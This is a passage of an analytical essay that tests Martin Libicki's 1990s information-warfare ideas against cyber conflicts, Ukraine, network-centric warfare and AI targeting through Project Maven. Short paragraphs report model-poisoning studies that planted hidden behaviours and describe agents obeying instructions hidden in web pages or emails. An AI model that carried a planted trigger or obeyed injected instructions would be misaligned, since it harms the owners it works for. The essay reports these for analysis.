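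US Cyber Command, created in 2010, is closer to what Libicki warned against than to what he proposed. It defends American military networks and attacks foreign ones, but does not run the satellites and sensors that supply the rest of the military with information. Many of the satellites went to the Space Force, created in 2019. Cyber Command gets its people from the military services. Libicki argued in 1994 that a command could unify operations, but that only a corps could give specialists their own doctrine, status and continuity. Supporters of a separate US cyber force now make a similar argument, and in December 2024 Congress ordered an independent study of the idea.

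China has tried both arrangements. In late 2015, as Libicki (2017) noted in *The Convergence of Information Warfare*, it merged its network and electronic warfare with its space and surveillance work. In April 2024 it split the resulting Strategic Support Force into forces for aerospace, cyberspace and "information support". The Information Support Force runs the networks that carry data to the rest of the military, so it is probably the closest counterpart to Libicki's corps. The split fits his view that these activities do not belong together, but China has explained too little about it for this to be strong evidence. In both countries, the resemblance to the 1993 proposal seems visible only in hindsight.

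### Was hacker warfare "grossly exaggerated"?

Libicki called hacking real but "grossly exaggerated as an element of war". He thought it mostly could not force a government to change its policy. A hacker exploits a particular flaw, which the owner can then repair. Repeated attacks therefore need either foolish administrators or ever cleverer hackers, and he doubted that an attacker could count on either. He estimated that if hackers shut down the whole American telephone system for a week, the lost output would be far smaller than in a modest recession. The public would probably become more hostile to the country responsible.

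Libicki also disputed a claim in a book on the Gulf War that American agents had disabled Iraq's air defence computers with a virus hidden in a printer. He pointed out that printers send computers messages such as "out of paper", and that a computer would treat anything else from a printer as an error.

Later events have undercut Libicki's confidence about defence. He thought that owners could secure important systems at modest cost, though he added that they might not bother. In 2017 he described the theft of 22 million personnel records from a US government office, but he still judged the total damage from cyber attacks, as distinct from spying, to be modest. A few months later the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

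Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2009 and 2010, is often the main evidence against sceptics. It showed that code can break machinery even on a network with no outside connection, which it reached on a USB stick. It also supports Libicki's point about architecture. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, had to wait for someone to carry the USB stick in, and delayed Iran's programme without persuading Iran to give it up.

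The war in Ukraine is a better test of coercion, because Russia had years to prepare. Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems as its invasion began in February 2022. In December 2023 Russian hackers shut down Ukraine's largest mobile operator, Kyivstar, for days, cutting off about 24 million customers. This was close to the case Libicki had imagined, and Ukraine went on fighting. Russia has relied mainly on missiles and drones to black out Ukrainian cities. Libicki had written that soft methods of attacking command centres were less cost-effective than "iron bombs on target", and the same seems to be true of attacks on power stations.

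Artificial intelligence may weaken his argument. Since 2025, AI companies have reported intrusions in which a model did much of the technical work, so attackers can increasingly count on having cleverer hackers. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, but a repair only helps if somebody installs it. So far AI has made crime and spying easier, but no government is known to have given in to a hacking campaign because of it.

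### Is cyberspace a place to fight?

The idea of information as a separate realm of war returned under the name of cyberspace. According to Butler's *Refocusing Cyber Warfare Thought* (2013), the Air Force put cyberspace into its mission statement and set up a provisional cyber command in November 2006. The Pentagon then adopted cyberspace as a "domain" of war alongside land, sea, air and space. Defense Priorities' *Understanding and countering cyber threats* treats the creation of Cyber Command as a sign of this militarised view.

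In *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012), Libicki accepted that modern forces depend on networks, but denied that this made cyberspace the new high ground from which to control everything else. The argument continues his case against supremacy, because commanders who think of a network as territory will want to seize it. Libicki (2014) added that cyber war would not be nearly as revolutionary as airpower.

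Some critics defended calling cyberspace a domain. Dorothy Denning, who named Libicki as a leading thinker on cyber warfare, questioned the common distinction between natural domains and a man-made one. The strategist Colin Gray accepted cyberspace as the "fifth geography of war", but called it an enabler of other operations and found predictions of catastrophe unconvincing. He and Libicki hardly disagree about what cyber weapons can do. Paul Withers, writing for the Royal Air Force's journal, called the classification controversial because cyberspace lacks the physical properties of the other four domains. The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* also rejected it, partly because it puts cyber operations in "too small a box".

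Libicki himself later came to a view similar to that last complaint. In 2017 he still held that the forms had stayed separate in the 1990s for good reason, because sensors, transmitters, content and code called for different expertise. But he now thought they were converging. Attackers could break into computers to spy, to spread propaganda and even to jam radios, by hijacking devices that transmit. The forms were also useful in the same situations, when an attacker wanted to harass a society without killing people or being clearly identifiable. Russia was already combining them in Ukraine. He suggested that Cyber Command's mission might have to change, though he recognised that a very secretive organisation would be awkwardly placed to run influence campaigns, which are public by nature. This was a substantial concession to Johnson's side of the argument, although Libicki based it on changes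 in technology that had barely begun in 1995.

### False data and quarrelling software

Libicki distinguished physical attacks on computers from syntactic attacks, which interfere with the movement of data, and semantic attacks, which corrupt the data's meaning. Later scholars of cyber conflict have credited him with a model of cyberspace that has physical, syntactic and semantic layers. Stuxnet included a semantic attack on the Iranian operators, whose screens showed recordings of normal readings while the centrifuges were failing.

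Libicki's main example was a future health server that would collect case histories from doctors and continually recalculate which treatments worked. An attacker could feed it false histories and make a useless drug look effective. He was not very worried, because few such servers existed, and by the time there were more, he expected digital signatures to keep out forged data and human reviewers to catch whatever looked phony.

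Large language models arrived before adequate safeguards did. They learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from strangers on the internet, and no staff could read it all. No digital signature can show that a document is true. Researchers showed in 2025 that replacing a tiny fraction of a model's training text with medical falsehoods made it more likely to give harmful advice, while its scores on standard medical tests barely changed. Other experiments that year showed that a few hundred planted documents could give a model a hidden behaviour, and that larger models did not need many more. These were mostly demonstrations, and no such attack is yet known to have done harm on a large scale. The work grew out of research on machine learning security and does not seem to owe anything to Libicki, but his health server example describes the problem well.

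Libicki was more playful about software agents, programs that would book flights, buy goods and negotiate contracts for their owners. He reasoned that an agent that can negotiate can also argue. It might recruit other idle agents, the other side might do the same, and a conflict over real goods could break out while the owners slept. He judged this possible but "not soon" relevant to national security. Agents that shop, book and write software are now on sale, and they have brought a simpler security problem than the conflict he imagined. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner.

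## Could better sensors show a commander everything that matters?

Libicki doubted that anyone could control information in general, but he thought better sensors could give an army a large advantage on a particular battlefield. American planners called this advantage dominant battlespace knowledge, which means knowing far more than the enemy about everything of military importance in an area and being able to act on that knowledge. The contributors to Libicki and Johnson's collection mostly agreed that the United States could gain this advantage, but they disagreed about how complete the knowledge would be and what a commander should do with it.

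### The system of systems

Admiral Owens's introduction lists 45 sensors, communication systems and weapons that American forces already had or had budgeted for. He thought the Pentagon considered them separately and so missed what they could do together. Sensors would report continuously in any weather, and computers would turn the reports into a picture of what the enemy was doing. Commanders who also knew the state of their own forces could then give each task to the unit best placed to do it. After each strike, the sensors would show what it had achieved, making the next strike more effective.

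Owens answered five criticisms. One was that enemies would find ways around the technology, as the Vietnamese had. He replied that no military revolution lasts for ever, but that a temporary lead is worth having and better information would help Americans adapt faster than their enemies. Another was that hackers could bring the whole system down. Owens expected security to improve, partly because optical fibre is hard to tap, and he thought that a system with many overlapping parts would degrade slowly. A third was that the force already worked and didn't need changing. He replied that the United States should use its lead to get further ahead.

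He was less convincing about the criticism that the system suited only another desert war. He agreed that enemy forces would be harder to see in Mogadishu or a jungle, but said this was no reason to stop trying. Critics also worried that the system would take resources from troops trained for close combat, and he answered mainly by asking what other approach would do better. He conceded the last criticism, that war is always confusing, and claimed only that the system would reduce the confusion enough to give American forces a large edge over anyone who lacked it.

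### What could US forces see by 2008?

In his chapter, Libicki considered what American forces might see by about 2008 in a square 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) on each side, large enough to cover Kuwait and its surroundings. He expected them to detect moving ships, large aircraft and tanks unless the enemy hid them well. He also expected them to locate missile launches, artillery and even most gunfire precisely enough to shoot back. He thought they would probably miss small, silent, stationary objects, such as non-metallic mines.

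Libicki did not expect anyone to watch the whole square in detail, because radio links could not carry the data. The square covers about 137 billion square metres. At a resolution of 0.1 metres, each square metre takes 100 pixels, so one image has about 13.7 trillion pixels. If the sensor records eight bands of the spectrum at one byte each, the image comes to about 110 trillion bytes. Even compressed to a tenth of that size, it would take about a day to send over a link that carries a billion bits a second, and the tanks would have moved by the time it arrived.

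Sensors therefore have to cue, filter and pinpoint. One sensor scans the whole area coarsely, software discards almost everything, and another sensor examines the rest closely. At one-metre resolution, for example, a tank is still several pixels long, but the full image is a hundred times smaller. Detailed images of a thousand suspicious patches, each 100 metres square, add only eight billion bytes. The software might look for straight lines, which are common on vehicles and rare in nature. Libicki expected artificial intelligence to take over much of this recognition, though he warned that the software would be very large and that the outcome of large software projects is unpredictable.

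However, the filter discards whatever its designers did not think to look for. Libicki's examples of such surprises were the German attack through the Ardennes and the American landing at Inchon. Faster links would not remove this problem, because a person or program would still have to decide what in the image matters. Satellites can now pass data to one another by laser at 100 gigabits a second, as Libicki thought they might have to, and at that speed the image would take about 15 minutes to send.

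Libicki also expected enemies to get better at hiding and at spotting American forces with satellite images and camera drones. He thought this exposure might change American operations more than America's own sensors would, because it would force troops, ships and supply dumps to keep their distance.

### The pickup truck

A tank on the wrong side of a border is almost certainly hostile, so detecting it is enough. A pickup truck is hard to detect from far away, and a sensor that does detect one still cannot show whether the people inside are armed and mean harm. Libicki (1997) returned to this problem in *Information Dominance*, using the examples of Somalia's armed pickups, which are hard to tell from trucks carrying machinery, and a peasant in her fields who may or may not be spying for guerrillas.

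Behaviour gives some clues. A line of pickups charging across a desert towards a fort looks like an attack, whatever they are carrying. When behaviour isn't enough, a commander needs informers and people who know the place. Libicki did not expect computers to make agents much easier to recruit.

He thought the knowledge was worth having anyway, because it would rule out the easiest kind of conquest. A government that could not mass its tanks would have to infiltrate disguised soldiers or encourage terrorism, which are slower and frighten the neighbours less. Events in Ukraine fit this argument poorly. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea within weeks using soldiers without insignia, helped by its bases there and by local sympathisers. Libicki had noted that such sympathisers would make an aggressor's task easier. In 2022 American agencies watched the Russian army mass on the border and warned the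 world, but Russia still invaded. Washington had already said that it would not send troops. Jeffrey Cooper, another contributor to the book, had written that such knowledge is pointless without the will and means to act on it.

### Vertical coalitions

Libicki proposed a way for the United States to act without sending many troops. In a "vertical coalition", it would supply the information and a local ally would supply the troops and weapons. If the ally knew exactly where each target was, rounds costing $10,000 to $100,000 could hit almost every time. Washington might also supply missiles that work only with its own encrypted targeting data. Unlike the Stinger missiles it had given Afghan rebels, which anyone could fire at anyone, these would be nearly useless to an ally who changed sides. Libicki thought the United States could sometimes shift the course of a war without leaving clear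 proof that it had intervened.

Four years later, *Illuminating Tomorrow's War* (Libicki, 1999) gave more space to the drawbacks. Information cannot save a country too small to field serious forces. The enemy may retaliate with terrorism, and American leaders may intervene too readily because the risk to them looks low. A threatened country may also look for friends who will commit more.

American support for Ukraine is the closest case so far. Since 2022 the United States has helped Ukraine locate Russian forces, while Ukrainians have done the fighting. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in February 2023 that the United States and its allies provided or confirmed the coordinates for the vast majority of strikes with American-supplied rocket systems. But the allies have also sent large quantities of weapons, and Ukraine has built its own drone and sensor network. The help also did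 not stay secret, since newspapers were describing it within months.

In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed Kyiv to negotiate. Libicki had listed the ability to cut off information as an advantage of supplying it instead of arms, because the supplier could restrain an ally who misused the help. For the ally, this is a serious weakness, since the supplier can cut off the information for any reason.

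### Smart weapons or better choices?

Two other chapters of Libicki and Johnson use the knowledge in almost opposite ways. In "DBK with Autonomous Weapons", Michael Sovereign of the Naval Postgraduate School started from the crisis of October 1994, when Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait and the United States rushed forces to the Gulf in Operation Vigilant Warrior. The Iraqis stopped short of the border, but Sovereign supposed that they had kept going, with 4,000 armoured vehicles.

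His American force had 30 fighters already in the region, a carrier with 50 attack aircraft, 100 long-range bombers, 18 Apache helicopters, 24 A-10 ground-attack aircraft and two brigades with rocket artillery. Another 100 aircraft would arrive within five days. Mines would slow the column. Many of the munitions would find their own targets, one type by sound and heat and another by heat alone, so the commander needed to know where each enemy unit was, but not each vehicle.

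Sovereign assumed that a munition had a 50 percent chance of disabling its target. He then cut the totals sharply, because many munitions would miss the column or target the same vehicle. A B-1 bomber could in theory disable 256 vehicles, but he counted only 25. His text puts the first-day total at 2,618 vehicles, but the figures in his table add up to 2,518. The discrepancy remains in Libicki and Johnson's revised edition of April 1996. Either total is more than 60 percent of the Iraqi force.

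The calculation leaves out all countermeasures, though Sovereign acknowledged that a real enemy would spread out and attack the sensors. He also assumed that bombers based in the United States would fly once every four days and credited a quarter of their kills to each day, so about a quarter of the "first day" total is a four-day average. A Pentagon study of a similar invasion had found that most of the vehicles would reach Kuwait despite heavy losses.

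Cost was less of an obstacle. Sovereign's plan needed 10,000 to 20,000 munitions at roughly $20,000 to $100,000 each, for a total of $200 million to $2 billion. Libicki later put the cost of Vigilant Warrior at almost a billion dollars.

James Hazlett, who had proposed the Information Corps with Libicki, wrote the other chapter, "Just-in-Time Warfare". He took the idea from factories that keep little stock and order parts as they need them. Military units would gather only where and when a fight required them, and then separate. Hazlett assumed that weapons would be scarce and commanders would have to choose their targets. With good information, they could ignore tanks that threatened nothing and wait for a clear shot at the rest. Unguided bombs might then be accurate enough. Hazlett hoped that knowledge would reduce the need for smart weapons, which Sovereign wanted to use to make up for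 gaps in knowledge.

Hazlett also gave computers more authority. Software would combine the reports, choose a weapon and issue the order. Unless a person stopped it or the software found that the attack broke the commander's rules, the attack would go ahead. Hazlett called this "command by negation". The commander would set the required level of confidence in advance, demanding near certainty against a nuclear power but perhaps only "more likely than not" against a weaker country.

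In one of Hazlett's examples, three sources detect the same missile launcher with 50, 45 and 35 percent confidence, and together they pass a threshold of 55 percent. He does not show the arithmetic. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one is right is about 82 percent. If the same decoy has fooled all three, their agreement adds no evidence. A commander who fires at 55 percent confidence accepts that up to 45 in every 100 such attacks may hit the wrong target.

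Hazlett thought automation could also prevent mistakes like the one in 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The example supports him, because the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

### What Libicki changed in 1999

By 1999 Libicki was taking the enemy more seriously and described conventional war as a game of hide-and-seek that both sides could play. He imagined fighting the Gulf War again in 2015 against an opponent who attacked American ships and ports instead of giving the Americans five months to unload. He also lowered his estimate of the share of Iraqi tanks and artillery pieces that American forces had found and destroyed before the ground war, from about half to about a third.

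Libicki made the pickup truck part of a general distinction between long-range war and what he called "mud warfare", fought among civilians or in dense terrain. In long-range war, things such as tanks and bunkers are targets because of what they are, while in mud warfare people and things are targets because of what they do, plan to do or have. Long-range war requires finding known kinds of object in unknown places. Mud warfare requires knowing a place well enough to notice when something is wrong, and Libicki thought more of the decisions there should move down to small units.

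Libicki wanted the Pentagon to build a "Grid", a network much like the Mesh but with shared databases that troops could query in new ways as a war changed. Its cost would depend more on how well an enemy hid its tanks than on how many it had. He warned that a network designed only for long-range war would encourage enemies to fight at close range on the ground.

### Network-centric warfare and its critics

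The Pentagon took up the more optimistic version. In a 1998 article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued for "network-centric warfare". They thought fighting power came more from the links between sensors, commanders and weapons than from platforms, and that units with a shared picture could coordinate without waiting for orders. Libicki had described the Navy's early work on the idea a few months before. He reported that American carriers operated off Taiwan in March 1996 with only three written orders, and that their crews communicated everything else in real time.

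David Alberts is the clearest link to the 1995 book. He wrote its chapter on command and then wrote *Network Centric Warfare* (1999) with Garstka and Frederick Stein. In 1995 he argued that with nearly perfect information, many battlefield decisions become mathematical problems. Computers could solve these while commanders thought about strategy, and staffs would shrink. Owens's system of systems had similar aims, and network-centric warfare probably owes something to both men. In 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put Cebrowski in charge of a new Office of Force Transformation.

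Barry Watts had already objected in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996), number 52 in the same McNair series as Libicki's monographs. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" to mean everything that makes real war differ from war on paper. Watts argued that sensors cannot remove its causes. Tired and frightened people can take in only so much. The information a commander needs is scattered across many places and minds, including the enemy's. Small accidents can also have large effects that nobody could have predicted. Watts accepted that technology might leave one side with less friction than the other, which is close to what Owens had said in reply to his critics. Watts and Owens differed over how far an army could rely on that advantage.

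H. R. McMaster thought that the Pentagon was relying far too much on "dominant knowledge." In *Crack in the Foundation* (2003), written at the Army War College, he argued that planners had begun to assume they would have it, when before they had only hoped to. If they expect to know where the enemy is, they send fewer troops, keep smaller reserves and depend on long-range strikes, which is dangerous if they are wrong. Alberts had indeed suggested in 1995 that armies should reconsider their large reserves. McMaster had commanded a tank unit at the 1991 battle of 73 Easting, which Cooper cited in the book to show the value of acting faster than the enemy.

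Recent fighting in Afghanistan supported McMaster's argument. During Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American forces concentrated their sensors on an area of about ten kilometres by ten. Libicki's square is almost 1,400 times that size. The political scientist Stephen Biddle found that the sensors had located fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before soldiers ran into them.

The Iraq War provided evidence for both sides. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in three weeks, with a much smaller force than it had used in 1991. But Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, whose battalion held a bridge over the Euphrates, later told *Technology Review* that his superiors had warned him of one Iraqi brigade and three arrived. Their tanks and armoured vehicles were in fairly open country, where the sensors should have been good at finding them. In the insurgency that followed, American forces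 faced Libicki's pickup truck problem across the country. They could watch a street for days without knowing who on it had buried a bomb.

Defenders of network-centric warfare reply that Owens never promised perfect knowledge, and that the occupation failed because the United States sent too few troops and planned badly. The second argument is weaker because McMaster had warned that faith in information would lead to that kind of planning.

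A better example for them is the special operations task force that General Stanley McChrystal commanded in Iraq. He told *Foreign Affairs* in 2013 that it went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006, largely by sharing intelligence faster. The number of raids does not show how many caught the right people. The task force depended on interrogations and informers as well as drones, as Libicki would have expected.

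### Maven and the school at Minab

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to make software recognise vehicles and people in drone video, the job Libicki had expected artificial intelligence to take over. It grew into a system, built largely by the software company Palantir, that combines data from many sensors and helps staff choose targets and match them with weapons. This is close to what Hazlett described, except that people are supposed to approve each attack. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven could do as much as a targeting staff of some 2,000 did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Alberts's prediction about staffs was right, at least for this task.

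The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners normally prepare many fixed targets before a war, so that average does not show how long anyone spent checking each target.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's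 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

Outsiders cannot say how much the software was to blame until the Pentagon publishes its findings. Old data can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American planners working from faulty maps and databases mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency and had it bombed. In both cases the building was easy to see but was misidentified. Libicki had noticed the same difficulty in the Gulf War, when American forces could see many of Iraq's nuclear sites but did not know what they were.

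Paul Bracken, a Yale professor, had warned in the 1995 book that an error could spread from one part of a network to the next. This worried him more than the failure of individual parts, and he thought that adding links would make errors spread more. He recommended extensive cross-checking. Software can do some of that, for example by flagging old images, but somebody may still have to find out who uses a building now. An army that uses AI to strike more targets with fewer staff leaves them less time for such checks.
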